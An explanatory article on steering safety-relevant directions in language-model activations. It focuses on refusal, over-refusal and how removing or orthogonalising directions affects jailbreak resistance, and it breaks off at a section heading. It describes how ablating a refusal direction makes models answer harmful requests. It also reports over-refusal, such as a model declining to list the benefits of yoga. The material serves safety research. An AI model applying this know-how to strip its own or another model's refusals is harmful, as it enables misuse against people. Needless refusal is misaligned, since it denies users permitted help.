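# Interference Between Safety-Relevant Directions in Activation Space

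## What a direction is and what counts as interference

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models further so that they refuse dangerous requests, answer truthfully, avoid flattering the user and treat social groups evenly. Researchers have found that several of these traits correspond, at least in part, to directions in the space of numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Engineers can shift those numbers along a direction while the model runs, which is called steering. Depending on which way they shift the numbers, they can make the model refuse more or less without retraining it.

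The finding raises the hope of modular alignment, in which researchers find a direction for each trait, correct each trait with a separate intervention, and combine the corrections to produce a safe model. This depends on each intervention leaving the other traits unchanged, so that a push toward truthfulness, for example, does not also weaken refusal. Experiments on this point are easy to misread, partly because "these two traits interfere" can be a statement about vectors, about the model's internal mechanisms, or about its behaviour.

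### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector h, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites h. Each computes something from h and adds the result back in:

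h′ = h + Attention(h and the earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's residual stream as a running sum that serves as a shared channel for all the components. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and activation space is the space of all the vectors it could hold. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's vector, h, into a probability for each possible next token. Steering is possible because the stream is a sum, so a vector that an engineer adds at layer 12 stays in it and all the later layers compute from the result. Steering can also cause side effects because many of those later layers serve other purposes too.

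The linear representation hypothesis is a guess about how h encodes meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised it in roughly this form: each feature of the text, such as its language or its sentiment, has a fixed direction w in activation space, and h is a weighted sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where each x is the strength of one feature in the text at hand. A safety trait would be one more term in the sum.

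The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If the hypothesis covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample was never one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset every time. For example, when researchers used a linear method to read from a small Othello-playing model which squares held black discs and which held white, it got 62–75% right, which looks like a failure of the hypothesis. It got 99% right when they tried "my disc" and "your disc" instead. Linear methods have worked fairly well for safety traits. Agarwal, Navani and Barez, whose 2025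 work the survey covers, studied refusal, hallucination, sycophancy and truthfulness, among other traits, and found that linear methods worked best around layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

### Finding a direction and pushing on it

The commonest way to find a direction is difference in means. Collect prompts or answers that have the trait and others that lack it, run the model on both, and subtract the averages:

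v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without it)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. This gave them a candidate vector for every layer and each token position just after the instruction. They tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model little. The length of such a vector matters as well as its direction, because it is the distance between the two averages. Contrastive activation addition applies the same subtraction to paired answers that differ only in the trait being studied, then steers the model with the result.

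Activation addition is the simplest form of steering. It replaces h with

h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. Directional ablation removes a direction. With r scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r is the coordinate of h along r, and ablation sets it to zero. Addition shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, whereas ablation removes whatever component along r is present, so it changes some prompts' activations a lot and others hardly at all. This difference matters for side effects. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer but ablated it at every layer to prevent the model from ever representing the direction.

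A probe measures a trait and leaves the model alone. It is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that a researcher trains on labelled activations:

P(trait present) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b. Although w is also a vector in activation space, it may not be the model's own direction for the trait. For example, if the French texts in a dataset are disproportionately about men, a probe for French will partly learn maleness, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Even a probe without this problem shows only that the information is present in h. Testing whether later layers use it to produce the answer requires an intervention. Interventions have limits too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds and ablates refusal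 directions to test whether they are relevant to refusal, but expressly does not claim that refusal operates through them.

### Refusal, truthfulness, hallucination, sycophancy and bias

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, gives working definitions of most of the traits at issue. Refusal means declining a harmful request. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Sycophancy is uncritical agreement with the user. The benchmark measures implicit bias with multiple-choice questions designed to elicit demographic stereotypes, and explicit bias by asking the model to agree or disagree with toxic statements about a group.

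Truthfulness, honesty and hallucination are harder to distinguish, and experimenters often conflate them. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. A model that represents a popular myth as true and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If the same model represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who insists it is Sydney, the answer is false, dishonest and sycophantic.

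Hallucination is unsupported content, even if it happens to be true, as with a lucky guess at a date. Siu and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text in the prompt, from extrinsic hallucination, which has no support in the prompt or the training data. In one part of their intrinsic test, the model is given a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and is scored on whether it answers from the passage, so the answer marked correct may well be false about the world. A vector that made a model stick more firmly to the facts could thus raise its truthfulness score and lower its score on this test. The scoring rules would explain that conflict without any interference inside the model.

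### Superposition

A model must track far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can do this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this packing superposition. It works because rarely active features are rarely active together, and because the number of vectors that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though only n can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions.

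The drawback is leakage, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and most later papers use the same term. The word can also mean a change in one trait's behaviour caused by an intervention aimed at another. This is the sense that matters for safety, and Siu and colleagues call it entanglement. "Overlap" is a clearer name for the geometric effect, and using it leaves "interference" free for the behavioural one.

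*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many dimensions a layer needs to store m possible features when at most k are active at once. If later layers may decode h by any method, about k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice. If each feature must be readable by a dot product, the requirement grows roughly with k², and about k²·log m dimensions are enough. Because the requirement grows only logarithmically with m, a layer can store a very large number of features. The number that can be active at once is more limited, because their leakage adds up. This matters for steering because adding a vector at several times its natural strength multiplies its leakage by the same factor, and training never exposed the later layers to leakage of that size.

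### A worked example

Take a trait vector v of length 8, meant to make a model more truthful, and a refusal direction r of length 1. Suppose the cosine between them is −0.25. Adding v to h changes the coordinate along r by

v·r = 8 × (−0.25) = −2

Whether a shift of −2 is large depends on the model. If harmful prompts average 5 on the refusal coordinate and harmless ones average 1, the truthfulness push moves an average harmful prompt halfway to the harmless average, and doubling α would move it all the way.

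A cosine of −0.25 is large in high dimensions, though it would be small in two or three. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/n, as *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) states, so the typical size of the cosine in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random vector of length 8 would typically move the refusal coordinate by about an eighth, whereas the vector here moves it by 2. The observed cosine is sixteen standard deviations from zero, and the bound that Garg and colleagues use for random vectors of plus and minus signs gives a probability below 1 in 10⁵⁵ for a cosine that large.

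So random directions don't explain the overlap. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because real activations, unlike random vectors, vary far more along some directions than others. Two difference-in-means vectors can both lean toward the same high-variance direction for reasons that have little to do with either trait, such as prompt length or formality. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between r and difference-in-means vectors for unrelated traits, taken from the same model at the same layer.

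An engineer who wants to protect refusal can project r out of the trait vector before adding it:

v′ = v − (v·r)r = v + 2r

The new vector has length √60, about 7.75, so the push has lost only 3% of its length. It no longer moves the refusal coordinate at this layer, but the next attention block and the next MLP compute non-linear functions of h + v′, and their outputs can have a component along r. Rescaling can also weaken refusal if the added vector is long, even if it has no overlap with r. Transformers normalise the activation to a fixed length before each block. If h has length 10 and v′ is at right angles to it, the sum has length about 12.6, so after rescaling, h's coordinates, including refusal, are about a fifth smaller than they would be without v′.

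Ablating r at every later layer would not repair this. It would remove the unwanted shift, and the model's ordinary refusal signal with it.

### Overlap, shared components and interference

Papers easily conflate overlap, shared components and interference, but none of these implies another. Overlap is a relation between two vectors. Two traits share components if their effects travel through the same attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) or the same MLPs. Interference is a change in behaviour.

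Two steering vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still act through mostly the same connections in a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) took three steering vectors for refusal, one from difference in means and two from training, and traced the connections that carried each one's effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections overlapped by about 90%. A set found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas random sets twice as large carried less than a tenth. This may be partly because most entries of a steering vector have little effect. Zeroing 85–96% of them preserved most of the steering effect, yet a cosine counts every entry. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two directions act through different connections. All three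 vectors targeted refusal, however, so the experiment does not show that directions for different traits share connections.

Vectors can also overlap heavily without one disturbing the other's measurement, because a model need not read a feature along the same direction it writes it. Garg and colleagues give each feature i a representation vector aᵢ, which the model adds to h when the feature is present, and a probe vector bᵢ, which recovers its strength. Feature j then disturbs the reading of feature i by bᵢ·aⱼ, whatever the cosine between aᵢ and aⱼ. In two dimensions, let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The probe b₁ = (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 on a₁ and exactly 0 on a₂, so any amount of the second feature leaves the first reading unchanged. However, if all the vectors must have length close to 1 and the readings must be accurate, each feature's probe and representation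 vectors must nearly align, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal. Real models may or may not meet these conditions.

An attention head adds a whole vector to the residual stream, and that vector can carry two traits along different directions. A head that matters for both truthfulness and refusal is therefore a reason to suspect interference, but doesn't establish it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that even orthogonal directions can affect each other under intervention. Only steering for one trait and measuring the others establishes interference. This test doesn't show how the interference happens, and Siu and colleagues, who run it on a large scale, make no claim about the mechanism.

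### What a right angle means

A deeper problem with cosines is that the angle itself may be partly arbitrary. Park and colleagues worked this out for the last step of a language model, where the probability of word y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), with λ(x) the final activation and γ(y) a vector for the word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A preserves all the dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, but it can change the angles among the word vectors. For example, if two concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine goes from 0 to 0.71. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of angles.

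What Park and colleagues would like a right angle to mean is causal separability: two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays put. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not. They then look for a measure of angle under which separable concepts come out orthogonal, the causal inner product, and under some assumptions arrive at

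⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The idea behind the formula is that learning that a random word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In Llama 2 7B most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly orthogonal under this measure, with sensible exceptions such as related verb forms. Adding the male-to-female vector raised "queen" over "king" and left the choice between "King" and "king" alone.

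Later work weakens the orthogonality result. Multiplying by an inverse covariance is a kind of whitening, which evens out the spread of the data across directions, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that whitening makes even random vectors nearly orthogonal. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a direct test on mathematical concepts, using a whitened estimator from Park's later work. The test statistic would be −0.71 for two orthogonal vectors of equal length. It was −0.70 for unrelated pairs and −0.67 to −0.68 for a concept and its parent category, which ought to be closely related, so near-orthogonality does little to distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Ordinary cosines may also work better than the theory implies, because *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that gradient descent,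 the procedure that trains these models, tends by itself to push independent concepts toward ordinary right angles. Finally, the proof for the causal inner product covers only the final layer, whereas steering usually works best in the middle layers.

The definition of separability is still useful because some pairs of safety traits fail it due to what the words mean, and no choice of direction will remove that coupling. A model that refuses a question gives neither a true nor a false answer, so refusal and truthfulness cannot occur in all four combinations. Similarly, a model that agrees with a user's stereotype is both sycophantic and biased.

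### Three possible answers

There are three competing explanations for why a push on one trait also changes another. The first is that the traits are separable, so each has a direction that changes it without affecting the other, and interference means the researcher chose the wrong vector. The second is that the traits are entangled because the model uses the same internal state for both, so no vector can change one without changing the other. The third is that part of the interference comes from crude vectors and large pushes. A difference in means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, even differences unrelated to the trait, and a large push moves h outside the range of values the later layers were trained on.

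If the third account is right, damage should shrink as the vectors improve, and Wollschläger and colleagues found a first example of this. Ablating the difference-in-means refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They trained a replacement vector with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts, and it cut that loss by 40% on average across seven models. In Gemma 2 9B, the score was 61.1 with no intervention, 52.8 after ablation of the ordinary direction and 56.7 after ablation of the trained one. The 3.9 points recovered had been lost because of flaws in the first vector. The remaining loss of 4.4 points could be due to real entanglement, or a better vector might recover those points too.

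## Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal is the trait whose direction researchers have studied most. A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" The second failure is called over-refusal, and developers want to reduce it without losing any refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusal and correct refusal differ only in which prompts trigger them, so they are a demanding test of whether an engineer can change one trait without affecting a closely related one.

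### One direction in thirteen models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating a single direction in each model removed much of this refusal and produced unsafe answers. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

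One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. They removed the refusal direction and tested the models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of them when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt. For Llama 2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%, while Qwen 7B complied with about three quarters or more either way. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording does not fully explain the gap. So something other than the removed direction could still produce refusals, at least in Llama 2.

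### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives one vector per layer and token position, so a researcher who uses it will not notice other directions that work equally well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them by training vectors to switch refusal on when added and off when ablated, again with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts. They then trained sets of mutually orthogonal vectors b₁, …, bₙ so that every mixture

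r = c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ, with all cᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

would also control refusal. The region that these mixtures fill is a cone. The weights cannot be negative because the reverse of a refusal vector pushes toward compliance.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it and ablating them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, and they declined faster in small models. This may be because small models have fewer residual stream dimensions, with 1,536 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B compared with 5,120 in the 14B version.

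All the vectors in a five-dimensional cone might act on one later component that produces the refusal, so finding such a cone does not imply that the model has five refusal mechanisms.

### Representational independence

If r and v are orthogonal, ablating v leaves the coordinate h·r unchanged at the point of ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this also holds in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured, at every layer, the cosine between the other direction and the model's activation at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. Ablating the trained direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in the later layers, and vice versa.

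They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l under study,

cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, r)

cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with r ablated, v)

The ablation acts at every layer, so the comparison at layer 20 includes everything the ablation changed in layers 1 to 19. Real directions satisfy the equations only approximately. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to satisfy them by penalising the squared difference between the two sides of each equation.

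Researchers found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each weakened refusal more than random vectors did, though those found later were less effective. When the researchers ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, each added direction weakened refusal further, and ablating four or more weakened it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this cumulative effect. This is fair evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. More varied training targets would have made it stronger, because every vector was trained on the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction.

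The definition relies on cosines, and ablating v raises the cosine between h and an orthogonal r even if h·r stays the same, because the ablation shortens h. If h has a cosine of 0.3 with v, the ablation shortens h by about 5% and raises the other cosine by about the same proportion. More importantly, the definition covers only activations, not behaviour. The directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues all control refusal, so two of them can be independent in this sense even though intervening on either changes the same behaviour. If the directions for two different traits met this definition, interference between them would be less likely but still possible.

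### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model before and after safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and the average harmfulness score of its answers to them fell from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones,

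h_new ≈ W·h_old + b

and split W − I, the part of the map that changes anything, into orthogonal directions ordered by size.

The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Smaller directions responded to how a request was framed. One, at layer 14, responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play attacks. A third responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a demand for a cheerful opening. When Pan and colleagues removed this third direction, the model stopped refusing attacks that use that combination but still refused the others, so parts of refusal can be changed separately.

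The main direction still depends on the small ones, since suppressing most of the small directions while leaving the main one alone changed the activation along the main direction and reduced refusal. The model had apparently learned to treat the style of known attacks as a sign of harm. After training on 80 examples of each attack, harmful prompts reworded to remove the telltale phrases still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 12% or less for the four other attacks. The list of directions may be specific to this experiment, since training on different attacks would presumably have produced different small directions.

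### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A question may lack necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some directions nearly coincide. For example, those for hate speech and for help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of 0.13 with a general safety direction and −0.06 with the over-refusal direction. The over-refusal direction is much closer to the safety directions, with a cosine of 0.63 with the general one and 0.72 with the one for crimes.

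The researchers then added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. At high strength, Gemma refused 98–100% of the harmful prompts and 88–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. The one for humanising requests made the model stress that it is not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Shared features may explain why the effects were so similar. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. Of its 16,384 features, between 421 and 591, depending on the layer, ranked among the thousand most related to refusal for all eleven categories. The researchers conclude that refusal has a rich internal structure,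 which linear steering reduces to a single control.

Steering this strong is a poor test of that conclusion, because any direction that makes a model refuse nearly everything will show the same trade-off. The paper's ablation results are evidence against a single trade-off that holds for every direction. Ablating the direction for crimes from Gemma removed refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Ablating the direction for humanising requests cut refusals of benign prompts from 50% to zero, but refusals of harmful ones only from 50% to 45%. In Llama, the same kind of ablation also brought benign refusals to zero, while harmful refusals rose to 64%. These results need repeating, because the test has only 100 benign prompts and sorting replies into refusals and compliance reveals little about the quality of the compliant ones.

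### How many dimensions control refusal

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions an engineer needs to control refusal reliably. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Adding the directions must induce the behaviour, ablating them must suppress it, and the answers must stay coherent. They compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

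A single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. It induced refusal about as well as five directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt also instructed the model to refuse them. The researchers also studied refusal in general by instructing a model to decline harmless requests, and five directions were not enough to control it. In Llama, adding the directions induced some refusal, but ablating them had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but made the answers less coherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress general refusal.

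This is consistent with the existence of cones, because one direction can be enough to control safety refusal even if many others would each be enough too. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also found that different ways of extracting a direction gave comparable control.

The contrast between safety refusal and general refusal is less secure. The researchers took the safety directions from prompts, before the model had answered, and the general directions from the ends of completed answers. Activations at the end of a written refusal may reflect the content of the text more than the decision to refuse, so the extraction method may partly explain why the researchers could not suppress general refusal. The test may also partly measure instruction following, because suppressing a refusal that the prompt requires means making the model disobey an instruction. Following instructions probably involves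 far more of the network than safety refusal does.

### Separating false refusals from true ones

Over-refusal occurs when a harmless prompt triggers a safety refusal, so the obvious remedy is to find a direction for false refusals and ablate it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. Their true refusal vector r is the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. They computed a false refusal vector w the same way, but replaced the harmful requests with pseudo-harmful ones, which sound dangerous but are harmless. The table gives the share of requests that Llama 2 7B answered after each intervention.

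| Vector ablated | Harmful requests answered | Pseudo-harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal, r | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal, w | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal with r projected out | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Ablating the raw false refusal vector cured over-refusal and destroyed much of the true refusal with it. Projecting r out first kept most of the benefit at almost no cost on harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues made the projection adjustable, which they call partial orthogonalisation:

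w′ = w − λ(w·r)r

The vector r has length 1, and λ is the fraction of w's component along r that is removed. At λ = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at λ = 1 it is orthogonal to r. Suppose w has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with r, close to the 0.63 between over-refusal and safety in the eleven-category experiment. At λ = 0.8, the new vector w′ has a component of 0.12 along r and a cosine of 0.15 with it. At λ = 0.6, the component is 0.24 and the cosine is 0.29. Ablating w′ removes more of the true refusal signal when this cosine is larger.

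Lowering the coefficient λ makes a model more willing to answer borderline requests. Asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1. At 0.8 it warned that this could harm the health of the fish, and at 0.6 it gave plain instructions. Compliance with harmful requests also rises as λ falls, so Wang, Hu and colleagues recommend staying between 0.8 and 1 for three of the four models in this comparison. λ could go lower for Llama 2 13B, which suggests that its true and false refusal vectors were further apart to begin with.

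Across five models, ablating the orthogonalised vector raised the share of hard pseudo-harmful requests answered by 13 to 51 percentage points. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose by at most about four points, and scores on general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. Taken alone, this is a success for modular alignment, because removing the component that two traits share allowed one to be adjusted with little effect on the other. But part of the success may come from moving to a different layer. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective true refusal vectors are around layer 13, while the most effective false refusal vectors shifted to layer 24 as λ rose to 0.6.

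### Resistance to attacks falls anyway

Wang, Hu and colleagues measured safety on harmful requests asked directly. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, added disguised ones. They divide the specificity of an intervention, its ability to change only what it targets, into three parts:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour survives, here the refusal of harmful requests.
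- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under changed conditions, here when a jailbreak precedes the harmful request.

They compared five ways of obtaining a vector: difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely, a combination of probing and such training, and partial orthogonalisation. They applied each to four models, learning the vectors from 256 examples and choosing strengths that raised compliance with pseudo-harmful requests without raising it for harmful ones. For the attack test, they combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 cases. Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

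In the main experiment, all five methods had explicit control, meaning that the vector was built to take the refusal of harmful requests into account. Partial orthogonalisation does this by design. For the other four, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of desired behaviour. Each cell below gives the score without steering and then the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points.

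| Model | Pseudo-harmful requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84%; +4 to +10 | 97%; −10 to +1 | 55%; −19 to −30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84%; +4 to +10 | 88%; −3 to +5 | 60%; −5 to −18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68%; +16 to +32 | 95%; −8 to +1 | 92%; −8 to −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63%; +9 to +18 | 92%; +4 | 60%; −10 to −16 |

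On the benchmark in the table, which also supplied the pseudo-harmful training examples, steering reduced over-refusal with every method in every model. On a second benchmark, the vector trained to make the desired answers more likely worsened over-refusal in two models, lowering compliance by 2 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 21 in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal of plainly harmful requests mostly did not fall, apart from a few significant drops of 7 to 10 points in the two Llama models, and general abilities mostly did not fall either. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama 3.1 8B as 35–55%, relative to a starting score of only 55%. The smallest loss, 5 points in Qwen, came from a vector that also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 29 points.

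Partial orthogonalisation did somewhat better than most of the other methods, but it still lost 25 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 9 to 12 in the other models. Explicit control made little difference. With difference in means, for example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points with or without it. This is partly to be expected for the four methods that add a vector, because three of them add the same vector to every prompt and the fourth varies only its strength. Extra training examples can change the vector's direction, but they can't make it push harmless requests toward compliance and harmful ones toward refusal.

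To explain the loss, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B at the last token of the prompt, reduced to the two dimensions in which they vary most. Jailbroken harmful requests lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal coordinate exceeds 2, and that plain harmful requests average 5, jailbroken ones 2.5 and pseudo-harmful ones 2.3. Shifting the coordinate by −1 lowers the pseudo-harmful requests to 1.3 and the jailbroken ones to 1.5, so the model answers both. The plain harmful requests drop only to 4 and are still refused, so a standard safety test does not detect the problem.

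On this account, both kinds of refusal depend on a single coordinate with a threshold, so lowering over-refusal moves every prompt toward the compliant side. The results for Gemma 2 2B fit this well. Across the five methods, each point gained on pseudo-harmful requests came with a loss of about one point in resistance to jailbreaks. The ratio differed in the other models, and the pattern was loose in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single coordinate is at best an approximation. The experiment covers no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

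A second experiment in the same paper showed the same pattern for hallucination. Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a passage might name the Duke Blue Devils as the 1994 college basketball champions, when the Arkansas Razorbacks had won. The share of answers that followed the passage rose by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy without any passage, the control measure, changed by no more than 7 points. The robustness test supplied a distracting passage on a related subject, such as a sentence about the 1996 champions. Accuracy on this test fell by 10 to 25 points, and in Qwen it dropped from 25% to between 1% and 8%. The steering had apparently made the models rely on any passage, relevant or not, so as with refusal, the intended behavior also appeared on inputs where it was unwanted.

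### Judging harm and refusing

If refusal is one coordinate with a threshold, a better remedy for over-refusal would use another signal that distinguishes disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report such a signal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they examined harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse it.

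The difference in means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusal rates does not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

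The first half of this result is convincing, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would not make a model say "Certainly". The second half is weaker, because refusal steering also favours words like "No". The model might have kept saying "No" because its assessment of the request had not changed, or because the vector was pushing it toward negative words. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether a "No" here counts as a refusal at all. The research team conceded in reply that the refusal direction may be shallow, directly eliciting refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

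Later work supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction and the refusal direction in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. That is small, but several times larger than chance would produce in a space of that size. The harm direction comes from the instruction and the refusal direction from a later position, so part of the angle between them may reflect the change of position rather than the difference between the concepts.

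The separation could explain why steering against over-refusal weakens resistance to attacks, and it suggests a way to avoid this. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations were grouped by the model's behaviour. Jailbroken and harmless requests should have similar activations there, because the model is about to answer both. They may still differ at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. The detector they built on that signal, using Qwen 2, correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. An engineer could in principle reduce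 refusal only where the harmfulness signal is low, which a fixed vector cannot do.

How well this would work depends on how often the harmfulness signal survives an attack. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins to answer, a less encouraging result than that of Zhao and colleagues, who found cases where the harmfulness signal stayed intact. Modular alignment usually aims to keep directions independent, but independence is a weakness here because an attacker can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* therefore fine-tunes the model to couple the two directions, so that representing harm also triggers refusal, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

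## Trait steering that weakens or strengthens refusal

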